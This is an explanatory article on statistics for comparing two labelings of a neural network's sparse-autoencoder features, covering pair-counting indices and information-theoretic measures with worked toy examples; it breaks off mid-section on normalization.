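# How to measure whether two interpretations of the same neural-network features agree

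## Features, labels and the question of agreement

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs by breaking its internal activity into pieces that a person can understand. These pieces are called features, and each one needs an interpretation, which is a short statement of what it stands for, such as "mentions of dogs". Nobody has a list of the features that a language model really uses, or of what they mean, so a researcher can't check an interpretation against a known answer. Researchers therefore often get a second interpretation, from another person, another model or another training run, and look at how far the two agree. Measuring that agreement is hard because it depends on what the two interpretations have in common to compare, and on how agreement is defined.

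### From activations to features

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Gemma-2-9b, an open Google model often used in interpretability research, this list has 3,584 numbers. Interpreting a network one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, at most 3,584 directions can be at right angles to one another.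 Any further features have to overlap with these, which does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

So researchers look for features among directions in the space of activations, whether or not a direction lines up with a neuron. The common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), itself a small network with two parts. From an activation vector $h$ the encoder computes a much longer list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero:

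$$z = \sigma(Uh + b)$$

The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from that list:

$$\hat{h} = Dz + c$$

Here $U$ and $D$ are matrices, $b$ and $c$ are constant offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets low values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets until the squared error between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ is small, while a penalty or a hard limit keeps $z$ sparse. Each column of $D$ is one direction, and the columns together are the dictionary. The corresponding entry of $z$ gives the strength of that direction on the current token. The feature "fires" when this entry is above zero. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) released SAEs for seven of its own language models. The models' activation vectors have between 2,048 and 5,120 entries, and the dictionaries have between roughly 32,000 and 128,000 directions. The encoder keeps the 50 or 100 largest entries of $z$ on each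 token.

Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and Shi and colleagues stress that this size should not be confused with the unknown number of features in the network. They therefore call the learned units "latents", a name that doesn't assume what the method is supposed to establish, namely that each unit corresponds to something the network itself uses. Most writers call latents features, which is harmless as long as nobody takes the name as proof that the network uses them.

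A dictionary also depends on the random seed used in training, the number that determines the starting weights. Two runs on the same activations with the same settings but different seeds produce different dictionaries.

### How a feature gets its label

An SAE produces directions without names, so a person names each feature by reading the texts on which it fires and working out what they share. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives two easy cases. A feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" has to do with mathematics, and one that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" has to do with typos.

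Scoring features by hand is slow. In the study by Bricken and colleagues, one author scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The main dictionary in that study held 4,096 features. Dictionaries now typically hold between 16,384 and 262,144, and language models do nearly all the labeling. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that others have since copied or adapted. It first runs 10 million tokens of text through the model and records where each feature fires. For each feature, it then picks 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marks the tokens on which the feature fires and how strongly, and gives the snippets to an "explainer" model, which writes a short interpretation. To test the interpretation, a "scorer" model uses it to predict which of a set of other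 snippets the feature fires on. The paper's estimate for writing the interpretations is about 200 dollars per million features.

Small choices in such a pipeline change the labels. When Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer only the snippets on which a feature fired most strongly, the labels were concise and specific but often failed to cover weaker cases. Snippets drawn evenly from the whole range of strengths could make the labels too broad to mean much. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses ten random phrases on which the feature fires and ten on which it does not. Two labelers can therefore disagree because they judge the same evidence differently or because they saw different evidence.

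### What there is to compare

In the simplest comparison, different labelers describe the features of one dictionary. Kim and colleagues compared labels from three language models, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for the same 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9b. They took the idea from qualitative social research, where several coders interpret the same material independently and their consensus substitutes for a truth that nobody can look up. They acknowledge that consensus is an imperfect substitute, since models may share a bias and agree on the same mistake. Their three labelers also worked from different inputs. Kim and colleagues gave Llama 20 snippets per feature but took the other two models' labels from Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features. Differences between the labels may therefore come from the snippets rather than the models. The labels are still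 easy to match, because each feature number refers to the same direction for all three labelers.

When two dictionaries differ only in their seed, their features have no given correspondence. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) explains why. If the rows of a trained SAE's encoder matrix are shuffled and the columns of its decoder are reordered to match, the SAE still computes the same function and contains the same features, but a number-by-number comparison with the original would show almost no similarity. Feature 500 in one run therefore has no special tie to feature 500 in another. Deciding which features correspond has to come before judging whether two runs agree, so it is part of the measurement.

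If the dictionaries also differ in size, any one-to-one pairing will leave some features unmatched. Bricken and colleagues followed the features that fire on base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. Their dictionary of 512 features had one such feature. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, which fired mainly on letters, on digits and on stretches that encode readable text, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. A larger dictionary can also combine a smaller one's features instead of splitting them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary of six can hold one feature for each color and one for each shape, so a blue square makes two features fire. A dictionary of nine can hold one feature for every combination, so a blue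 square makes only one fire. Neither dictionary is wrong, and Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of size is subjective. They advise researchers to try several sizes and keep what suits the task.

Both of these comparisons need a common set of objects. These can be pairs of features that point in similar directions, or the texts, which are the same for every dictionary. Bricken and colleagues used the texts when they linked features across dictionaries of different sizes by how similarly they fired on the same tokens. However, many features fire on each token, so features sort tokens into overlapping sets, while the standard statistics for comparing groupings assume that groups do not overlap.

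### A labeling divides the features into groups

Labels on a shared set of features do meet that assumption. If every feature has exactly one label, grouping the features by label produces a partition, a set of groups that do not overlap and together include every feature. *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity* (Gates, 2025) defines a clustering as a partition, so the large statistical literature on comparing clusterings applies to labelings without modification.

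Grouping features by label discards the wording of the labels. If one labeler writes "mathematics" on four features and another writes "equations and proofs" on the same four, both produce the same group, so nobody has to decide whether the two phrases are synonyms. The drawback is that a labeler who swapped "law" and "code" throughout would produce the same partition as one who got them right. Features also share a group only when a labeler reuses a label, as often happens with short labels. A labeler who writes a unique sentence for every feature puts each one in its own group.

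A toy case with 12 features shows how the comparison works. Suppose labeling A groups them by subject: features 1 to 4 fire on mathematics, 5 to 8 on law, and 9 to 12 on code. Labeling B splits each of these groups in half. Labeling C ignores subject and groups features by the kind of token they fire on, so features 1 and 5 might belong together because both fire on numerals. Labeling D gives each feature its own label.

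| Labeling | Groups |
|---|---|
| A | {1,2,3,4} {5,6,7,8} {9,10,11,12} |
| B | {1,2} {3,4} {5,6} {7,8} {9,10} {11,12} |
| C | {1,5} {2,6} {3,9} {4,10} {7,11} {8,12} |
| D | {1} {2} {3} {4} {5} {6} {7} {8} {9} {10} {11} {12} |

The clash between A and C is plausible. Bricken and colleagues found many features that fire on one token in one context, such as "the" in mathematical prose, and a labeler could reasonably name such a feature after either the token or the context.

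The basic record of how two labelings relate is the contingency table. It has a row for each group of one labeling and a column for each group of the other, and the cell $n_{ij}$ holds the number of features that are in both row group $i$ and column group $j$. For A against B:

| | {1,2} | {3,4} | {5,6} | {7,8} | {9,10} | {11,12} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **{1,2,3,4}** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
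| **{5,6,7,8}** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **{9,10,11,12}** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

And for A against C:

| | {1,5} | {2,6} | {3,9} | {4,10} | {7,11} | {8,12} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **{1,2,3,4}** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **{5,6,7,8}** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **{9,10,11,12}** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two tables have the same row and column totals and differ only in how their entries are arranged. Each group of B lies within one group of A, whereas each group of C is split between two groups of A.

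Counting pairs of features reduces a table of any size to four numbers, a step that *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs* (2019) credits to Fowlkes and Mallows. In the notation of *Element-centric clustering comparison unifies overlaps and hierarchy* (2017), $N_{11}$ is the number of pairs that share a label in both labelings, $N_{10}$ the number that share one only in the first, $N_{01}$ the number that share one only in the second, and $N_{00}$ the number that share one in neither. The labelings agree on the pairs counted in $N_{11}$ and $N_{00}$ and disagree on the rest.

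All four counts can be computed from the table. A group of $n$ features contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Summing this formula over the cells gives $N_{11}$. Summing it over the row totals gives the number of pairs that the first labeling puts together, and subtracting $N_{11}$ from that number gives $N_{10}$. The column totals give $N_{01}$ in the same way, and $N_{00}$ is the number of remaining pairs. Twelve features make 66 pairs. A puts 18 of them together, six in each of its three groups, and B and C each put six together. In the table for A and B, six cells hold a 2 and each contributes one pair, so $N_{11}=6$. In the table for A and C, no cell holds more than 1, so $N_{11}=0$.

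| | $N_{11}$ | $N_{10}$ | $N_{01}$ | $N_{00}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 6 | 12 | 0 | 48 |
| A with C | 0 | 18 | 6 | 42 |

Entropy needs no pairs. Pick one feature at random and ask how uncertain its group is. If group $i$ holds a share $p_i$ of the features, the entropy of the labeling is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Some of the literature, including *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015), uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit. When all groups are the same size, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of groups. A therefore has an entropy of $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits; B and C have $\log_2 6$, about 2.58; and D has $\log_2 12$, about 3.58. Cutting every group in half adds one bit. B and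 C have equal entropy even though they have no pairs in common, because the entropy of a labeling depends only on the sizes of its groups. Comparing two labelings by entropy therefore also requires the cells of the table, which record the features their groups share.

Researchers have used "agreement" in four senses. In pair-counting measures, two labelings agree when they put the same features together and keep the same features apart. In entropy-based measures, they agree to the extent that knowing a feature's label in one labeling reduces uncertainty about its label in the other. For researchers who compare whole dictionaries, agreement usually means that the features of one dictionary can be paired with close counterparts in the other. Researchers who treat a label as a prediction of where a feature will fire can say that two labels agree when they lead to the same predictions on new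 text, even if their wording differs.

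## View one: labelings agree when they put the same features together

Anyone who labels a set of features also decides whether the two features in each pair share a label. Pair counting compares two labelers on those decisions, using only the four counts $N_{11}$, $N_{10}$, $N_{01}$ and $N_{00}$.

Comparing labelings by pairs of features has several advantages. The wording of the labels doesn't matter. The labelers can use different numbers of labels, and nobody has to match one labeler's labels to the other's. Neither labeler has to serve as the reference, since most pair-counting indices give the same value when the two are swapped. The simplest index, the Rand index, is also easy to explain. Gates describes it as the probability that two labelings agree on a pair drawn at random. Warrens and van der Hoef (2022), in *Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison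 Indices Based on Counting Object Pairs*, think this natural interpretation is probably why the Rand index remains popular, although they advise against using it.

### Six ways to combine four counts

The Rand index is the share of all pairs on which the labelers agree, whether they both join the pair or both keep it apart:

$$R = \frac{N_{11}+N_{00}}{N_{11}+N_{10}+N_{01}+N_{00}}$$

Labelings A and B agree on 54 of 66 pairs, so their Rand index is 0.82. The Jaccard index leaves out the pairs that both labelers keep apart. It takes the pairs that at least one labeler joins and gives the share that both join:

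$$J = \frac{N_{11}}{N_{11}+N_{10}+N_{01}}$$

For A and B this is 6 out of 18, or 0.33.

The two Wallace indices each start from one labeler's joined pairs:

$$W_1 = \frac{N_{11}}{N_{11}+N_{10}} \qquad W_2 = \frac{N_{11}}{N_{11}+N_{01}}$$

$W_1$ is the share of the first labeler's joined pairs that the second labeler also joins, and $W_2$ is the share of the second's joined pairs that the first also joins. B joins 6 of A's 18 joined pairs, and A joins all 6 of B's, so $W_1 = 0.33$ and $W_2 = 1$. A large gap like this suggests that one labeling is finer than the other.

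The correlation coefficient treats each labeling as a list of 66 entries, with a 1 for every joined pair and a 0 for every other pair. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two lists. If $M$ is the total number of pairs, and the two labelers join $m_1$ and $m_2$ of them, it equals

$$CC = \frac{M N_{11} - m_1 m_2}{\sqrt{m_1 m_2 (M-m_1)(M-m_2)}}$$

The first index of Sokal and Sneath is the mean of four rates. Two of them are the Wallace indices, and the other two are their counterparts for pairs kept apart:

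$$S = \frac{1}{4}\left(W_1 + W_2 + \frac{N_{00}}{N_{00}+N_{10}} + \frac{N_{00}}{N_{00}+N_{01}}\right)$$

For A and B, the four rates are 0.33, 1, 0.80 and 1, with a mean of 0.78.

| Index | A with B | A with C |
|---|---|---|
| Rand | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Jaccard | 0.33 | 0 |
| Wallace 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Wallace 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation | 0.52 | −0.19 |
| Sokal–Sneath | 0.78 | 0.39 |

The correlation for A and C is negative because they share fewer joined pairs than unrelated labelings would. If A joins 18 of 66 pairs and C joins 6, unrelated labelings with groups of these sizes would share about 1.6 joined pairs on average, while A and C share none.

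The correlation coefficient and the Sokal–Sneath index are much less common than Rand or Jaccard, but Gösgens, Tikhonov and Prokhorenkova (2021), in *Systematic Analysis of Cluster Similarity Indices*, prefer them on formal grounds. They also ran eight clustering algorithms on 16 datasets and measured how often indices disagreed about which of two algorithms came closer to a reference grouping. The correlation coefficient and the Sokal–Sneath index disagreed in only 3.6 percent of the comparisons, so the choice between them rarely matters.

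All six indices need labels that repeat. Labeling D gives every feature its own label, so it joins no pairs, and $W_2$, the correlation and the Sokal–Sneath index all require dividing zero by zero when D is compared with A. This is a practical problem for automated labelers that write a new sentence for each feature. Someone has to merge those sentences into shared labels before counting pairs, which requires the judgments about wording that pair counting was supposed to avoid.

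### Why Rand stays high when the labelings share no pair

A and C have no joined pair in common, yet their Rand index is 0.64, because 42 of the 66 pairs are apart in both labelings and the index counts each of those as an agreement. This is the lowest value possible for groups of these sizes. A joins 18 pairs and C joins 6, so they can disagree on at most 24. The highest possible value is 0.82, which A reaches with B, whose groups are the same sizes as C's. A reader who assumes a scale from 0 to 1 will mistake the worst possible result for a fairly good one. Gates and Ahn (2017) point out in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* that the Rand index reaches 0 only when one labeling puts all the features in a single group and the other puts each feature in its own group.

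The range shrinks further as the number of labels grows. Kim and colleagues studied a dictionary of 16,384 features. If two labelers each divided those features among 256 labels, with 64 features per label, each would join 516,096 of the roughly 134 million pairs of features, or 0.4 percent.

| | Rand | Jaccard | Wallace 1 and 2 | Correlation | Sokal–Sneath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No joined pair in common | 0.992 | 0 | 0 | −0.004 | 0.50 |
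| Half the groups identical, the other half sharing no pair | 0.996 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| All groups identical | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Scores now range only from 0.992 for total disagreement to 1 for perfect agreement. The Sokal–Sneath index has a milder version of the same problem. Two of its four rates concern pairs kept apart, and in a large dictionary both are close to 1 whatever the labelers do, so the lowest score is about 0.50.

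A narrow range is a problem only when the labelings being compared have groups of different sizes, which they usually do. When the sizes are the same, $N_{11}$ determines the other three counts and all six indices rise with it, so they rank the labelings in the same order. That order can change when the sizes differ. The Rand index is higher for A and D (0.73) than for A and C (0.64) only because D joins no pairs, which leaves fewer possible disagreements with A.

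Gösgens and colleagues encountered this at a news aggregator that groups articles by event. They scored two candidate algorithms against a grouping made by hand. The first scored slightly higher on Rand (0.9915 against 0.9901), while the second scored higher on Jaccard (0.46 against 0.43), the correlation coefficient and the Sokal–Sneath index. In an online trial, users preferred the second algorithm. This was a single trial in one product, but it shows that when Rand scores differ only in the third decimal, users can prefer the algorithm with the lower score.

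The dispute is about whether a pair of features that both labelers keep apart is evidence of agreement. Warrens and van der Hoef follow the statistician David Wallace, who in 1983 called such pairs rather neutral. This seems right when there are hundreds of labels, since almost any two features end up apart. But keeping two features apart takes more judgment when there are only three or four labels, and Jaccard loses some information by ignoring those decisions. Still, recent advice is fairly uniform. Rand is the only measure that Fränti advises against in *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (2026), because it is close to 1 for almost any reasonable clustering. The adjusted Rand index, which rescales Rand so that unrelated labelings score zero on average, has largely replaced it.

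### Large groups count for more

The main objection to pair counting, which applies to all six indices, is that the same mistake counts more in a large group than in a small one. A feature in a group of size $k$ has $k-1$ partners, so a labeler who wrongly takes it out of the group gets $k-1$ pairs wrong.

Warrens and van der Hoef make this precise for the Wallace indices. Let $n_i$ be the size of group $i$ in the first labeling, $P_i = n_i(n_i-1)/2$ the number of pairs in it, and $w_i$ the share of those pairs that the second labeler also joins. Then

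$$W_1 = \frac{\sum_i w_i P_i}{\sum_i P_i}$$

This is an average over groups, with each group weighted roughly by the square of its size. The same weights apply to the Jaccard index, which depends only on $W_1$ and $W_2$, and to the adjusted Rand index.

Suppose a labeler gives one label to 100 features and ten other labels to three features each. The large group contains 4,950 pairs and each small group contains 3. Now suppose two other labelers label the same features. The first keeps the large group intact but gives each of the 30 features in the small groups its own label. The second makes only one mistake, giving a single feature from the large group its own label.

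| | Pairs in dispute | Rand | Jaccard | Correlation | Sokal–Sneath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten small groups broken up | 30 | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| One feature taken out of the large group | 99 | 0.988 | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.988 |

On every index, the labeler who lost ten of eleven labels has higher agreement with the original than the labeler who misplaced one of 130 features.

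The effect also occurs in real data. Warrens and van der Hoef compared eight known classes of bacterial protein with four groups found by a standard clustering algorithm. Two of the classes contained only two proteins each, and the algorithm separated both pairs. $W_1$ was still 0.88, because the two largest classes had 86 percent of the weight.

Rand is somewhat less sensitive to group size, but for an unhelpful reason: it also counts pairs that both labelings keep apart as agreement. In another example from Warrens and van der Hoef, with two groups of 20 objects and two of 8, the labelings agree perfectly on the small groups and mix up the large ones evenly. Both Wallace indices fall to 0.54, while Rand stays at 0.74.

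Gösgens and colleagues argue that extra weight on large groups suits some applications. Their example is a program that sorts a user's photos by the person in them and shows the biggest groups first. Errors in large groups are worse there, because the user will look closely at those groups and would rarely notice a mistake in a small one. They make the same argument for news aggregators, but they also cite earlier researchers who wanted no extra weight on large groups when grouping texts. *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (2025) reports no consensus on whether an index should be sensitive to group size. As a rule of thumb, *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* recommends the adjusted Rand index when the reference groups are large and equal in size, and a measure based on entropy when the sizes are uneven and some groups are small.

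Fränti describes a choice between counting all objects equally and counting all groups equally, and considers dominance by large groups acceptable in the first case. This only partly justifies pair counting, which gives large groups far more weight than counting every object equally would. A label on 100 features covers about 33 times as many features as a label on three, but 1,650 times as many pairs. For feature labels, the reply from photo sorting works if the aim is a rough overview of what a dictionary contains, but not if the study is about a rare concept that only three features represent.

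The simplest remedy is to report more than one number. Warrens and van der Hoef recommend giving a chance-corrected version of $w_i$ for each group, or the distribution of those values when there are too many groups to list. They also suggest counting how many groups score above a high threshold, such as 0.95, and below a low one, such as 0.50. If only one number can be reported, they propose the plain average of the $w_i$, which weights every group equally. In the example with 100 features and ten groups of three, this average is 0.09 for the labeler who broke up the small groups and 0.998 for the one who misplaced a single feature, which reverses the ranking in the table. But a label used only once has no pairs, so it has no $w_i$, and a label on two features counts as much in the average as one on 100. Warrens and van der Hoef acknowledge that nobody has studied these variants thoroughly.

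Weighting the groups differently adds information that the four counts leave out. Gates compares a labeling of 100 objects, with groups of 60, 20 and 20, to three others with the same group sizes. In one comparison, a group of 20 is identical in both labelings. In another, no group is identical, and the agreement comes mostly from 49 objects that the two large groups share. The four counts are the same in all three comparisons, so the Rand index is 0.677 each time, and any other index built from those counts also gives all three the same value.

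## View two: labelings agree when knowing one tells you the other

Information measures use every cell of the contingency table instead of the four pair counts. They are based on how much shorter a message conveying one labeling can be when the receiver already has a second labeling of the same features. The more the two labelings have in common, the more bits the sender saves.

Sending labeling A from scratch takes 1.58 bits per feature, which is A's entropy. If the receiver already has B and knows which of B's groups make up each group of A, the sender doesn't need to send any more bits. If the receiver has C instead, the sender still has to send one bit per feature, because C groups together features that A separates. For example, features 1 and 5 share a group in C, but feature 1 is in A's mathematics group and feature 5 is in its law group.

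### Counting the bits saved

Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of all features that lie in group $i$ of A and group $j$ of B, and let $p_i$ and $q_j$ be the shares in each group. The conditional entropy of A given B is the average number of bits per feature that the sender still has to supply:

$$H(A \mid B) = -\sum_{ij} p_{ij} \log_2 \frac{p_{ij}}{q_j}$$

Mutual information is the saving:

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B) = \sum_{ij} p_{ij} \log_2 \frac{p_{ij}}{p_i q_j}$$

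It is zero when the two labelings are statistically independent, and swapping A and B does not change it. As with pair counting, the wording of the labels has no effect, and the labelings can have different numbers of groups.

The variation of information adds up what each labeling leaves unknown about the other. It is a distance, so lower values mean closer agreement. Meilă (2005), in *Comparing Clusterings*, writes it as

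$$VI(A,B) = H(A) + H(B) - 2I(A;B) = H(A \mid B) + H(B \mid A)$$

| Compared with A | Bits needed for A, given the other | Bits needed for the other, given A | Mutual information | Variation of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 1 | 1.58 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0.58 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 1.58 | 2 |

The variation of information is a metric, meaning that it is symmetric, is zero only for identical partitions, and obeys the triangle inequality. The distance between two labelings is therefore never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. For example, A and B are 1 bit apart, B and C are 2 bits apart, and A and C are 3 bits apart, which is the most the inequality allows. The triangle inequality makes the measure convenient for comparing three or more labelers, since two labelers who are both close to a third cannot be far from each other.

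Information measures also give less weight to large groups than pair counting does. In the earlier example with one group of 100 features and ten groups of three, every pair-counting index gave a better score to the labeler who broke up the small groups than to the one who misplaced a single feature. By the variation of information, the second labeler is closer to the original, at 0.06 bits compared with 0.37. Gates explains that when two labelings are close to independent, mutual information is roughly proportional to Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which divides each cell's squared departure from independence by the count expected there. A few extra features therefore add a lot in a cell where almost none are expected, and small groups have many such cells.

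Some researchers choose information measures because they penalize finer labelings less. *VampPrior Unleashed* (2026) evaluates a clustering method that doesn't know the number of classes in advance, and prefers normalized mutual information to the adjusted Rand index. Splitting a true class into two coherent halves separates many pairs of items that belong together, which lowers the adjusted Rand index, but it loses no information about the class. The paper gives the example of an algorithm that divides pictures of shirts by sleeve length. It would be odd to count that as a mistake.

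### Rival ways to normalize

A saving of 1.58 bits is all there is to save on A, but would be a small part of a labeling with hundreds of groups. Researchers therefore usually divide mutual information by some combination of the two entropies to get a score between 0 and 1. The usual name for the result is normalized mutual information (NMI), whichever combination they choose:

| Mutual information divided by | A with B | A with C | A with D |
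|---|---|---|---|
| the smaller entropy | 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| the geometric mean | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| the arithmetic mean | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| the larger entropy | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

The arithmetic mean is the most common choice, but a score labeled "NMI" could use any of these. The current documentation for *normalized_mutual_info_score*, in the Python library scikit-learn, gives the arithmetic mean as the default, while another copy of the documentation gives the geometric mean. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, recommend normalizing by the larger entropy. One minus the resulting score is the normalized information distance, a metric that stays between 0 and 1.

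The scores for A and C are above zero even though each group in C covers as many subjects as it can. A group of two features can't cover all three subjects, so labelings with these group sizes must share at least 0.58 bits of information. The arithmetic-mean score of 0.28 is therefore the lowest possible for these group sizes.

Interpretability researchers also apply the formula to the features themselves. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) treats each SAE feature as a yes-or-no variable for whether it fired on a sample of text. For every pair of features, it computes the mutual information and divides by the geometric mean of the two entropies. Without this division, two rare features that always fire together would score below many pairs of common features that are less closely related, because rare features have low entropy, which limits their mutual information. The study then links the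 top one percent of pairs and uses a community-detection algorithm to find densely connected groups, which gives 814 clusters of at least four features. These clusters partition the features they include, so a researcher could compare them with a labeler's groups.

### The labeling that groups nothing

Labeling D gives each of the 12 features its own label, so it groups none of them together. Yet its mutual information with A is 1.58 bits, the highest value possible and the same as B's. Its normalized score of 0.61 is more than twice C's. Even by variation of information, D is closer to A than C is.

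Newman, Cantwell and Young (2019), in *Improved mutual information measure for classification and community detection*, call this a complete failure of the measure, since someone who knows only D knows nothing about A. They criticize the variation of information less, because D's distance from A keeps growing as the number of features grows. But the variation of information can still rank labelings in the wrong order. Suppose there are 16,384 features and a labeling sorts them into 256 groups of 64. A labeling that gives each feature its own label is 6 bits away from it, while a labeling that also has 256 groups of 64, but never groups together two features that the first one does, is 12 bits away.

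Newman and colleagues give two less extreme examples in which mutual information favors a labeling with too many groups. One is a network of friendships in a university karate club, which researchers agree splits into two communities. An algorithm that found two groups and misplaced one member scored 0.788 bits per member, while another that found four groups, also with one member clearly misplaced, scored 0.807. The second example is 178 Italian wines made from three kinds of grape. A clustering into three groups misplaced only five wines and scored 1.380 bits, but a clustering into six groups scored 1.409. *Proof of biased behavior of Normalized Mutual Information* reaches the same conclusion mathematically for the normalized score, whose bias is clearest when an algorithm finds more groups than actually exist.

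An automated labeler can therefore raise its score by writing more specific labels, even if the extra distinctions aren't real.

### The cost of sending the table

The mistake lies in the proviso about the receiver who holds B. This person can work out A for free only after learning which groups of B belong to which group of A. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2024), in *Mutual information and the encoding of contingency tables*, set out everything that the sender has to transmit:

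1. the number of groups in A;
2. the sizes of those groups;
3. the contingency table between A and the labeling that the receiver holds;
4. A itself, chosen from the labelings that fit the table.

Without a second labeling to draw on, the sender skips step 3 and chooses A from all the labelings with the right group sizes. The first two steps cost the same either way and cancel out. The usual formula for mutual information compares only the final steps and drops the cost of the table. Newman and colleagues restore it. Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the group sizes and $\Omega$ the number of possible tables with those row and column totals. The reduced mutual information, here in bits for the whole set, is

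$$I_{\text{flat}} = \log_2 \frac{n!\,\prod_{ij} n_{ij}!}{\prod_i a_i!\,\prod_j b_j!} - \log_2 \Omega(a,b)$$

The first term is the mutual information, written as a count of labelings. The second is the information needed to identify one table when all tables are equally likely.

In the toy case, there are 34,650 ways to divide 12 features into three labeled groups of four, so sending A alone takes 15.1 bits. That is 1.26 bits per feature rather than the 1.58 given by the entropy formula, which is a close approximation only for large sets. With B or C, 2,385 tables have the right totals. With D, 34,650 tables do, one for each labeling, because each column has a single 1 whose position gives that feature's group in A.

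| Receiver holds | Bits saved on A, before the table | Cost of the table | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 15.1 | 11.2 | 3.9 |
| C | 9.1 | 11.2 | −2.1 |
| D | 15.1 | 15.1 | 0 |

D's saving disappears because the sender of that table has already sent A. The negative value for C means that ignoring C and sending A directly would take fewer bits.

The correction also reverses both rankings above. In the karate club, the two-group division has 16 possible tables and its score becomes 0.670 bits per member. The four-group division has 428 and its score becomes 0.550. For the wines, the scores become 1.266 for three groups and 1.202 for six. When Newman and colleagues varied the number of groups from two to six, the ordinary measure kept rising while the reduced one peaked at three.

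This term becomes negligible in a large dictionary if the number of labels stays fixed while the number of features grows. But Newman and colleagues show that it never becomes negligible if both labelings have roughly $\sqrt{n}$ groups or more. For the 16,384 features that Kim and colleagues studied, $\sqrt{n}$ is 128, and automated labelers can easily use more labels than that.

### A cheaper way to send it

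Jerdee and colleagues think the reduced measure overcorrects. It encodes every possible table with a message of the same length, but people mostly compare labelings that resemble each other, and the tables for these are uneven, with a few large cells and many zeros. A good code would use shorter messages for such tables.

Their code sends the table one column at a time, using the Dirichlet-multinomial family of probability distributions. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven the columns are likely to be. When $\alpha$ is near zero, nearly all the probability goes to columns whose features are all in one cell. When it is 1, every column is equally likely, and higher values favor an even spread. The sender picks the value that makes the message shortest. If each group of the second labeling lies inside one group of A, the best value is zero, and each column takes only the bits needed to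 name that group, which is $\log_2 3$ in the toy case. A similar code sends the group sizes.

Dividing by the value for A compared with itself puts the results on a common scale:

| Score against A | Ordinary | Reduced, all tables equally likely | Reduced, improved code |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.37 | −0.26 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the paper's first example, 27 objects form three groups, and a second labeling splits each group into three. The ordinary score is 1, the older reduced score is below 0.5, and the new one is 0.75. In another example, 19 objects form four groups. One labeling matches the four groups except that it splits one of them into four, while another merges the second group with part of the first. The older reduced score is much higher for the merged labeling, and the new score is higher for the split one by a similar margin. Jerdee and colleagues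 expect most observers to prefer the split labeling.

To see how often the choice matters, they generated 100,000 artificial networks with known communities, ran six community-detection algorithms on them, and scored the results with both reduced measures. When the algorithm's answer was close to the truth (a score above 0.8), the old code could need a message ten or more times as long as the new code's to describe the same table, and the mutual information could change by 20 percent or more. The new code did slightly worse in a handful of cases, all with scores below 0.2. These tests show that the two measures differ in realistic conditions, but whether the new scores are the right ones depends on the argument about message length.

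Any code gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest message, as Jerdee and colleagues acknowledge, so someone may find a better code and change the scores again. In 2019 Newman and colleagues defended using the same message length for every table as the natural choice for anyone without special knowledge of the subject. They also criticized adjusted mutual information, which subtracts the average for random labelings, because it in effect sets the message lengths as if the labelings were unrelated. Each of these scores depends partly on a judgment about which tables are typical.

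### Dividing by the reference alone

The second half of the proposal concerns the denominator. *NMINE* (2026), which adopts this half, summarizes the objection to symmetric normalization. If the denominator includes the entropy of the labeling under test, a labeling can rank higher just by having low entropy, even when it recovers less information about the reference.

The toy case can produce such a reversal. Let labeling E be the same as A except that feature 5 has moved into the mathematics group. E shares 1.28 bits with A, less than the 1.58 that B shares. But E has three groups and B has six, so dividing by the mean entropy gives E a score of 0.82 and B only 0.76. If the denominator is A's entropy alone, it is the same for every candidate and can't change their order:

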